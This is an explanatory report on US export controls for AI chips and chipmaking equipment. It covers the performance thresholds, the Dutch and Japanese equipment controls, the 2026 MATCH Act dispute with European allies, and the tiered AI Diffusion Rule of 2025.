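# Trade-offs between protecting national AI leadership and preserving allied access to computing hardware

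## What is controlled, and the three aims of the controls

Export controls on AI hardware let a government decide who abroad may buy the processors that train and run AI models, and the machines that make those processors. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022 and later extended parts of them to dozens of other countries. American officials have three aims: to keep a technological lead, mainly over China; to keep allied governments cooperating; and to keep American exports and investment growing. These aims often conflict over allied access to compute, meaning computing power for AI, whether a user owns the chips or rents them from a data center.

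### Who makes an AI chip

For the purposes of the controls, an AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to warrant government attention. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does many thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. For the largest jobs, developers wire thousands of chips together in one data center. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. In a report on possible sales to China, the Washington think tank IFP described the H200, released in 2024, as essentially an H100 with more memory. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

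American companies design most leading AI chips. Epoch AI attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. But these companies rely on others for manufacturing, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

TSMC supplies two of the three critical AI chip components that Epoch AI tracks. These are the logic wafers, which carry the circuits that do the arithmetic, and the advanced packaging, which joins those circuits to memory on a single base. The third, high-bandwidth memory, comes mostly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. TSMC depends on machines from abroad. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron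 supply equipment for other steps. Tom's Hardware reported that most finished chips then go into servers produced by Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron.

A government that wants to keep AI chips from China therefore has to deal with suppliers it does not govern. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 or more times before the product reaches its buyer. After the first controls took effect, an American official conceded to Reuters that unilateral measures "will lose effectiveness over time" if other countries don't join. Allied governments can join only as far as their own laws allow. Allen and Goldston found that many lack equivalents of the main American legal tools, though most can restrict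 at least some advanced chips and equipment if they choose. Chinese officials have also repeatedly threatened countries that considered joining.

Hosting part of the AI supply chain does not always give a government much say over it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements and distinguish where companies are headquartered from where the work happens. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have links to nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips, while Vietnamese companies have links to one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

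China is also a supplier. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers receive originates there, and China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates, puts China's exposure to chip supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States.

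### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and the main number for AI chips is 3A090. The exporter needs a license if the rules restrict the destination. A license is government permission for a particular export, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a country. A license exception is a standing permission to ship without an individual license if the shipment meets stated conditions.

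A company that applies to export AI chips must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract and state the chips' combined processing power, according to the regulations as they appeared in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces them. BIS then generally limits the license to the quantity on the order.

License requirements depend on the destination's country group. Group D:5 contains the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise other security or weapons concerns, and groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), requires a license for AI chips going to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. The rule extended the requirement to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates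 and much of Central Asia. BIS reviews applications for the arms-embargoed countries and Macau with a presumption of denial, and those for the other restricted countries with a presumption of approval. A buyer in one of those other countries loses the presumption of approval if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, as a Chinese company's data center in Dubai would.

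Other controls apply to specific organizations, uses and services. The Entity List names companies and institutions, including Huawei, that need a license to receive American goods. End-use controls cover otherwise unrestricted items when the buyer intends to use them for a sensitive purpose, such as making advanced chips. Controls on services limit how American citizens and companies may help such a project, even when no American product is involved.

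These controls would cover much less without the foreign direct product rule, which applies them to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The rule gives BIS authority over an AI chip that goes from a TSMC plant to a Taiwanese server factory and on to a customer in Asia without ever entering the United States. In December 2024 BIS extended its authority over foreign chipmaking machines to those that contain any American-origin chip, and it counts chips made with American machines as American. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world.

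Two gaps in the controls, diversion and remote access, come up throughout the later disputes. Diversion is passing controlled chips on to a buyer or country not permitted to have them, often through a company in a third country. Remote access is using chips in another country's data center over a network. Controls on shipments do not by themselves stop remote access, because no chips are shipped to the user. To speed up trade, BIS can approve a company it trusts in advance as a validated end user, which can then receive controlled items without a license for each shipment. BIS made data centers eligible for this approval in 2024.

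### How powerful is too powerful

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Many chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same result for both. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result applies.

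An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations. Multiplying either figure, in trillions, by the number of bits gives about 15,800.

Paragraph 3A090.a, which covers the most powerful chips, applies to a chip that meets either of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 together with a performance density of at least 5.92.

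Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The H100 measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of roughly 19, so it passes both tests easily. Its predecessor, the A100, has a TPP of 4,992 and only just passes the first. The density test is meant to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers to do the work of big ones.

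Researchers also use TPP to measure mixed stocks of chips in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the amount of compute with the same TPP as one H100, so an A100 counts as a little under a third of one.

The thresholds took this form because the first version failed. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rule covered chips that reached 4,800 on a similar measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by making chips with slower connections for the Chinese market. One of them, the H800, had the same arithmetic power as the H100. BIS later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, as Allen and Goldston recount. The October 2023 rule dropped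 the test of connection speed, added a test of density and applied the controls to more countries.

### Where the compute is

In the most recent estimate, dated October 27, 2026, Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together, allied or not, have roughly 18 percent.

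*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026), explains that customs records can show where advanced AI chips go after packaging, because nearly all of them are packaged in Taiwan. The American share of newly acquired compute has been rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18 percent by chip count but smaller by compute, because many of the chips there are weaker models.

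An older method added up the known clusters of AI chips in each country. Using it, Epoch AI put the United States at about three-quarters of the total in May 2025 and China at 15 percent, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. However, the dataset described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds. The customs method is the better guide because it does not depend on companies announcing what they have built, but customs data do not record smuggled chips accurately. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute and close to 4 percent of the world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents that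 Stanford HAI reports.

AI compute is distributed differently by owner than by location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A Microsoft data center in Germany counts toward Germany's share by location, but an American company decides who may rent it. An allied country's small share by location therefore probably overstates how much compute its government could count on in a dispute with Washington.

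### Why the aims conflict

The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that sorted the world's countries into tiers, starts from three findings that describe the conflict. First, exporting advanced chips anywhere raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. Second, the world cannot get the full benefit of AI unless trusted organizations outside the United States obtain large quantities of chips. Third, American developers may need large clusters abroad to stay ahead.

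Keeping chips at home minimizes the risk of diversion, but restricting allies' access could damage the lead that the controls are meant to protect. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that Japan and the Netherlands might then refuse to adopt further bans on selling chipmaking equipment to China or limits on servicing the machines already there. In the worst case, they might lift existing restrictions, and Chinese chipmakers would catch up quickly. Good relations with allies support the lead. Allied restrictions cut off supplies that China could otherwise buy outside the United States, and Australia, Canada and Norway have the large-scale electric power that American companies will struggle to find quickly enough at home.

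Much of the argument over the lead and growth is about backfill, in which a competitor from another country replaces a restricted supplier's sales. In the public comments on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Foreign sales can also strengthen the lead by giving American cloud companies customers and data centers around the world. But unrestricted sales can weaken it if cheap energy and subsidies draw the largest data centers to countries that do not share American interests.

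The risk of backfill in AI chips currently looks small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so it could not supply many of the buyers that Nvidia might lose. Epoch AI expects the figure to fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. South Korea, a US ally, makes most of that memory, so keeping it from Huawei depends heavily on South Korean cooperation. The case for not worrying about backfill therefore assumes that this cooperation continues.

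Alliance cohesion and growth should be the easiest pair of aims to reconcile, since selling chips to an ally serves both, but scarcity makes this harder. IFP points out that, when supply is tight, making older Nvidia chips for China takes memory, logic and packaging capacity away from newer chips for American and allied buyers. Nvidia earns money from either sale, but the allied customer may have to wait. Allies that join the controls also lose money because their companies give up sales in China, and they have an obvious grievance if American companies keep selling there.

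### Control, promotion and leverage

The Carnegie Endowment's analysis, written in May 2025 as the Trump administration prepared to repeal the tiered rule, uses a related distinction between control, promotion and leverage. Control means keeping the most powerful chips and AI systems in the United States or among close allies. Promotion means selling American AI products as widely as possible. Leverage means trading access to chips for concessions from other governments.

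Control roughly corresponds to the aim of protecting the lead, and promotion to the aim of growth. Leverage can serve any of the aims, depending on what Washington asks for. For example, a crackdown on smuggling would protect the lead, while lower trade barriers would help exporters. No term in this scheme corresponds to alliance cohesion, although the analysis lists damaged relations as a drawback of both control and leverage.

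Each approach has problems when a government pursues it alone. A worldwide license requirement with routine denials would shut American cloud companies out of foreign markets and slow their construction of data centers. Abandoning all controls outside the arms-embargoed countries would let smuggling through third countries continue and leave Washington with little to offer in a negotiation. Negotiating separately with every government would require more officials than the State and Commerce Departments have. Carnegie cites a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, which the Biden administration spent months helping to broker. Washington could also make a bad trade, such as giving up advanced chips in exchange for larger purchases of American soybeans.

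For these reasons, Carnegie recommends keeping some form of country tiers, with more countries in the favored group and a clearer way to join it. Allies also have leverage. Japan and the Netherlands can delay cooperation on equipment in many ways, and Washington has few means of forcing them. Its main legal fallback would be to apply the foreign direct product rule broadly to their companies, which Carnegie considers diplomatically and strategically risky.

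## Chipmaking equipment and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

Restrictions on AI chips slow China only as long as Chinese companies cannot make comparable chips themselves, so the United States also restricts the machines used to make such chips. Five companies sell most of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. An advanced plant needs hundreds of machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, deposit and etch thin layers of material, and clean and inspect the wafers.

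No American company makes the advanced lithography machines that print circuit patterns on chips, so keeping them from China depends mainly on the Dutch and Japanese governments. In etching and deposition, by contrast, American companies compete with Tokyo Electron, and an American ban that Japan doesn't match may simply shift sales to Japanese companies. Allen and Goldston recount that in December 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said Washington had to work with its allies so that China couldn't "just buy this stuff" from them instead.

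### The American controls of October 2022

Under the rule of October 7, 2022, exporters needed a license to send certain listed machines anywhere in China, or to send almost any other American item there if the buyer would use it to make advanced chips. American citizens and companies also needed a license to support such production.

Allen and Goldston give the original thresholds for an advanced chip as 16 nanometers or below for logic chips, 18 nanometers or below for DRAM (working memory), and 128 or more layers for NAND (storage). The nanometer figures label generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller means newer. BIS based the restriction on Americans' services on an authority it had traditionally used against weapons of mass destruction. It made the novel judgment that help with advanced chips could amount to support for such weapons.

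American engineers stopped work at Chinese plants within days of the services restriction, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. ASML's other employees could continue, as could Tokyo Electron's. Applied Materials warned investors that the rule could cost it up to $2.5 billion in sales over the following year, and Lam Research gave a similar figure.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

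In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reportedly agreed in Washington that the Netherlands and Japan would add their own export controls. The three governments never published the agreement. The Dutch and Japanese controls are national measures because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing export control forum, requires unanimity.

From July 23, 2023, Japanese companies needed a license to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, covering cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection, to all but 42 countries and regions. A Dutch rule that took effect on September 1, 2023 required a license to export certain lithography and deposition machines outside the European Union. Neither rule names China, though China is plainly the main destination affected.

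The Dutch government has kept ASML's newer kind of lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019 by withholding a license. The 2023 rule dealt with the older kind, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which shine light of a longer wavelength through a film of water. A chipmaker can use these machines to print finer patterns than they were designed for by exposing each layer several times. This is slower and wastes more chips, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used it to produce the 7-nanometer-class processor in a phone that Huawei released in 2023.

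The first disagreement over items was therefore about how old a DUV machine had to be before it could be sold safely. The 2023 Dutch rule applied to machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometers or less, which meant ASML's 2000i and later models. Overlay error is how far one layer of the chip is misaligned with the next, and it must be small for repeated exposure to work. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese plant. The Dutch government took over licensing both models in September 2024, and in April 2025 it extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

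Each time, the United States adopted stricter controls first and the Netherlands later matched them in part. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this as the usual pattern, with the United States giving the Netherlands and Japan time to match its controls.

The remaining differences lie more in the rules on licensing, unlisted items and servicing than in the lists of machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments decide applications case by case, while BIS starts from a presumption of denial for much of the same equipment. American companies also need a license to supply unlisted items to advanced Chinese plants. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained to BIS in January 2024 that foreign competitors faced no such restriction and could also keep servicing machines at those plants.

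Servicing may be the most important of these differences. Chipmaking machines need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, and many could not run well for long without the manufacturer's help. A ban on new sales lets China keep using the machines it already has, while a ban on servicing would gradually reduce their output. The Dutch government requires licenses for some parts and software, but it has not adopted the American ban on support for advanced plants.

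The allies' weaker legal tools explain only part of the gap. Allen and Goldston concluded that enforcement capacity and willingness to act matter too. Allies also face economic risks if they act. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of equipment. According to the same report, Toyota feared that China would cut off minerals needed to make cars.

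### The December 2024 rule and its exemption

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, and a companion rule added 140 companies to the Entity List. Because of the chips inside them, nearly all modern foreign machines came under American jurisdiction if they were going to China or to certain listed companies.

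BIS then exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. A Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands may need a Dutch license, but it does not need an American one under the new equipment rules. BIS treated the exempted countries as having comparable controls or as partners in the same effort. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel, all of which host equipment factories.

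The exemption is valuable to a government on the list because its companies deal with its own officials, who keep the final decision on each sale. A government outside the list can try to earn the same treatment by tightening its controls.

The rule is a threat to allies because BIS claimed jurisdiction over everyone's equipment and then exempted its allies. BIS could bring ASML or Tokyo Electron under American licensing by removing the Netherlands or Japan from the list of exempt countries, without a new act of Congress or the ally's consent. Dutch and Japanese officials negotiate over future controls knowing that Washington could do this if the talks fail.

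But the exemption is a blunt way to close the remaining gaps. It applies to a whole country, including types of equipment whose export the country does not control, so a listed government loses nothing by declining to match a particular American rule. BIS can respond to a small disagreement only by tacitly threatening a very large penalty, which an ally may reasonably doubt it would impose.

The same rule restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. South Korea got no exemption from this restriction, although its companies make most of this memory. Samsung and SK Hynix needed American permission to sell the restricted types to China even when they made them in South Korea.

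### Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

South Korea and Taiwan had another reason to worry about the equipment controls because their companies own large chip plants in China. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing. According to industry estimates in 2023, these plants made about 40 percent of Samsung's NAND and a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. Much of their output crosses the October 2022 thresholds, so strict enforcement would have cut the plants off from American machines and parts.

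BIS gave the three companies one-year permissions in October 2022. A year later, it made the Korean companies' permissions open-ended by approving their plants as validated end users. TSMC's plant in Nanjing received the same status in 2024.

The Trump administration withdrew these approvals. On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that the Korean companies would lose their status in 120 days, and TSMC confirmed a few days later that it would lose its own at the end of the year. Officials called the approvals a loophole that disadvantaged American-owned competitors, which had no similar privilege. BIS said it would license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not expansions or technology upgrades. It expected about 1,000 additional license applications a year.

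That many separate applications would have been hard for everyone involved to manage. A chip plant runs around the clock, and a missing part can stop a production line. When the old status expired at the end of December 2025, the United States replaced it with annual licenses covering shipments to the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants during 2026.

The companies avoided an immediate shutdown but lost the assurance they had under the open-ended approvals. Chip plants take many years to pay back their cost, and the owners now need Washington's permission every year to maintain them. This gives the United States regular leverage over two of its closest partners in Asia. The annual approvals may also help Chinese competitors. If the Korean plants cannot upgrade, their technology will age while the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC improve theirs, and some Chinese customers will probably switch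 to those suppliers.

### Who has paid for the controls

Almost all toolmakers' sales to China rose, despite early fears that American companies would lose sales there to allied ones. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party calculated in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) that the five big toolmakers sold about $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and nearly 39 percent of their combined sales.

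China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. Its share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from roughly a quarter in the year to March 2023 to 44 percent a year later. China's share also rose at the American companies, from 28 percent in the 2022 financial year to 37 percent in 2024 at Applied Materials, and from 31 to 42 percent at Lam Research.

Chinese companies kept buying chipmaking machines despite the export controls, mainly because they were building many plants for older chips, which the controls largely don't cover, and stockpiling machines in case the rules tightened again. Some of this demand was temporary. China still accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to LatestLY's *US lawmakers introduce bipartisan MATCH Act to tighten semiconductor equipment exports*, but the company expected that share to fall to a fifth in 2026.

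The controls presumably still cost the toolmakers some sales, because without them China would also have bought their most advanced machines. The figures suggest that each company's losses depended on which customers its own government had restricted, and American companies faced the broadest restrictions.

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) tried to measure directly how export controls affect American suppliers. They used data on supply relationships to find American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to the controls, then compared them with other American companies before and after the restriction. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, the difference in how they changed is the effect of the controls.

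The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total. Their profitability, bank borrowing and employment also fell. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the government had not restricted. The researchers found no evidence that they made up for this with new partners at home or in friendly countries.

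The study covers suppliers in many industries, so its numbers do not estimate the cost of the October 2022 equipment rule. A fall in share prices also reflects investors' fears of future events, such as Chinese retaliation or further controls. The sales figures above show that the worst of those fears had not come true for toolmakers by 2024. Still, the finding on replacement customers matters for the argument about growth. If American suppliers do not find new buyers among allies, controls take away income that would have helped pay for the research on which part of the technological lead depends. The study did not measure the security benefits of the controls.

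### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties concluded that the differences between American and allied rules had lasted too long. In April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would turn the implicit threat in the December 2024 exemption into a legal deadline.

The U.S. House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets two standards for allies. One applies to machines and covers all of China and other countries of concern. Allies would have to refuse to export any equipment that those countries cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The bill names some of this equipment, including every DUV immersion machine regardless of its overlay, which would end the argument over which of ASML's older models are safe to sell.

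The other standard would require allies to refuse nearly all equipment, parts and servicing to plants in countries of concern that make advanced chips, and to any facility connected with SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. A joint research agreement is enough of a connection, and the rule covers connected facilities even if they make old chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers want to restrict whole companies because the five named chip companies could otherwise buy machines for an older plant and later move them to a more advanced one.

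Servicing, in the bill's definition, includes installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. The timetable for an ally that makes the equipment would be as follows:

- **At once:** American officials open talks with the ally.
- **After 60 days:** They give Congress a list of the equipment and facilities that the bill covers.
- **After 90 days:** They brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies.
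- **After 150 days:** They either certify that all such allies have adopted the controls or name those that have not.
- **Up to 240 days:** They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps.

If an ally misses the deadline, American agencies must apply the controls to that country's exports. They could claim jurisdiction over the finished machines or restrict how the ally's companies use American components. An ally that later adopts the full controls can get the American ones lifted. If it then weakens its own, the American controls return. The act would expire after five years.

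The Dutch and Japanese record suggests that a 150-day deadline is tight. Japan's controls took effect 177 days after the reported agreement of January 27, 2023, and the Dutch controls took effect after 217 days. Both governments would have missed the deadline even though they had already agreed to act, but they would have met an extended one.

The bill exempts existing plants in China for as long as they are owned by companies headquartered outside the countries of concern. The Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants qualify. They would still need any American licenses they need now, and new plants for advanced chips would not be exempt.

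Supporters say the bill would help both the technological lead and American companies. A statement on the website of the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's Senate sponsors, argues that the United States and its allies have a massive lead in advanced AI chip production but can keep it only by acting together. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to level the playing field. That is a fair description of how the bill treats allied companies, but the bill would also tighten the rules for American toolmakers, whose three largest companies earned about $19 billion in China in 2025. American toolmakers would compete on more equal terms, but in a smaller market.

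ChinaTalk explains that if ASML or Tokyo Electron kept servicing machines in violation of the foreign direct product rule, the United States could cut them off from American technology, fine them and even seize assets. ASML could hardly ignore that threat, since it makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. But the AI chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia also depend on ASML's machines. Cutting ASML off would damage the American lead more quickly than anything China could buy from the company, so the threat works only if the United States never has to carry it out. Fines would be easier to use but would start a legal and political fight with an ally.

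The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment had already removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures, but had left the main proposals intact.

### The allied response

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since the spring. In June 2026, Dutch ministers were in Washington to discuss it for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Despite the dispute, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain partnership, that same month.

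Dutch ministers argue that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies may export, and that the MATCH Act threatens sales at ASML, the country's largest company, according to IO+'s *Kabinet wijst Amerikaanse MATCH Act over ASML-export af* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" in late November and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

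Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterward. He added that existing European controls were effective and that nothing was leaking. German industry also has a stake, since Zeiss and Trumpf are key ASML suppliers. Zeiss warned of a disproportionate burden on European companies and disruption to chip supply chains.

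Šefčovič and the bill's sponsors mean different things by "leak." European controls may well stop every shipment that European law forbids. But the sponsors object to what the law allows, especially the servicing of machines in advanced Chinese plants, so better enforcement in Europe would not settle the dispute.

Japan has at least as much equipment business exposed. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies that the bill could affect. China's 2024 threats also complicate Japan's choice, because they concerned the same sales and servicing that the bill would make Japan prohibit.

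The bill was most likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for adding a group of chip export bills to it (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Jetten said his cabinet would send Congress a letter of concern, following one from the Dutch parliament (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby in Washington (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

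IO+ reported on December 8 that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. But that evening negotiators released the text of the defense bill, which included the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. Both chambers still had to vote. If the final act keeps the April version's deadlines and becomes law before the end of December, the Netherlands and Japan will have until May 2027 to align their controls, or until August with an extension.

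## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: how it divided countries and rationed chips

Equipment controls limit how many AI chips China can make, but they don't stop Chinese companies from buying American-designed chips through shell companies or remotely using such chips located in other countries. Both practices worried American officials, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025).

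The Biden administration responded on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to send an AI chip to any country, with exceptions, and capped the compute that most countries could import. Companies had until May 15 to comply but never had to, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts. The rule was formally removed in 2026, but its text still shows how much compute the Biden administration was willing to let each country have, and on what terms.

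### The reasoning

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) saw a risk of chips being diverted even from allied countries, but it also found that spreading the benefits of AI required foreign sales and that American leadership might require data centers abroad. It therefore needed a way to tell risky exports from useful ones.

BIS chose to ration chips by quantity and location. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips running for months, while a university or hospital usually needs far fewer. BIS could therefore allow small orders almost anywhere, steer the largest clusters to countries where it thought diversion was unlikely, and require security measures for many of the orders in between. This was a new use of the controls, as earlier rules had kept even small numbers of chips from China because BIS believed the Chinese military could use them.

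The rule placed no new limits on using a finished model over the internet, so any company that could already pay for access to an American model could still do so, whatever country it was in.

Officials also had an administrative reason for the rule. Since October 2023, companies in the Gulf had needed a license for each purchase of AI chips. The Emirati company G42 got its licenses only after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials liked the outcome but found the process too slow to repeat for every country, and wanted a standard procedure that would produce similar deals.

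### A license for every country, and eighteen exceptions

The rule began with a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, those in paragraph 3A090.a, and for computers containing them. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for these chips to every destination. Before this, a Polish or Brazilian company could generally buy H100s without a US license. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centers stayed largely exempt.

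BIS then exempted companies from 18 partners. Twelve are European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said that each partner had to have government measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States.

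The second criterion is vague, and BIS did not explain how it judged individual countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* infers that loyalty was not enough, since the list omits Poland and the three Baltic states, and that Washington also wanted partners with export controls and enforcement similar to its own. A place in the chip supply chain probably helped too. South Korea and Taiwan made this list a month after BIS left them out of the exemption for chipmaking equipment.

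The exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data center was. A data center in Germany qualified if it belonged to a German company but not if it belonged to a Polish one. The buyer had to certify once that, without permission from BIS, it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS this certificate only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

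BIS kept its presumption of denial for the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Every other country went into a middle group, which included Brazil, India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 19 of NATO's 32 members. *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database of technology regulation, puts the middle group at about 120 countries. Commentators usually call the three groups tiers one, two and three.

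The rule was a new restriction for most of these countries, but CSIS points out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a license for any purchase. The rule would have let them buy small quantities without one.

A separate exception let private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau receive AI chips without a license in order to develop, produce or store chips and servers. These shipments did not count against any country's limit. The companies had to keep count of the chips that entered and left each facility and could not use them to train models.

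### Small orders and country allocations

In the middle group, the rule treated a purchase differently depending on its size and on who was buying.

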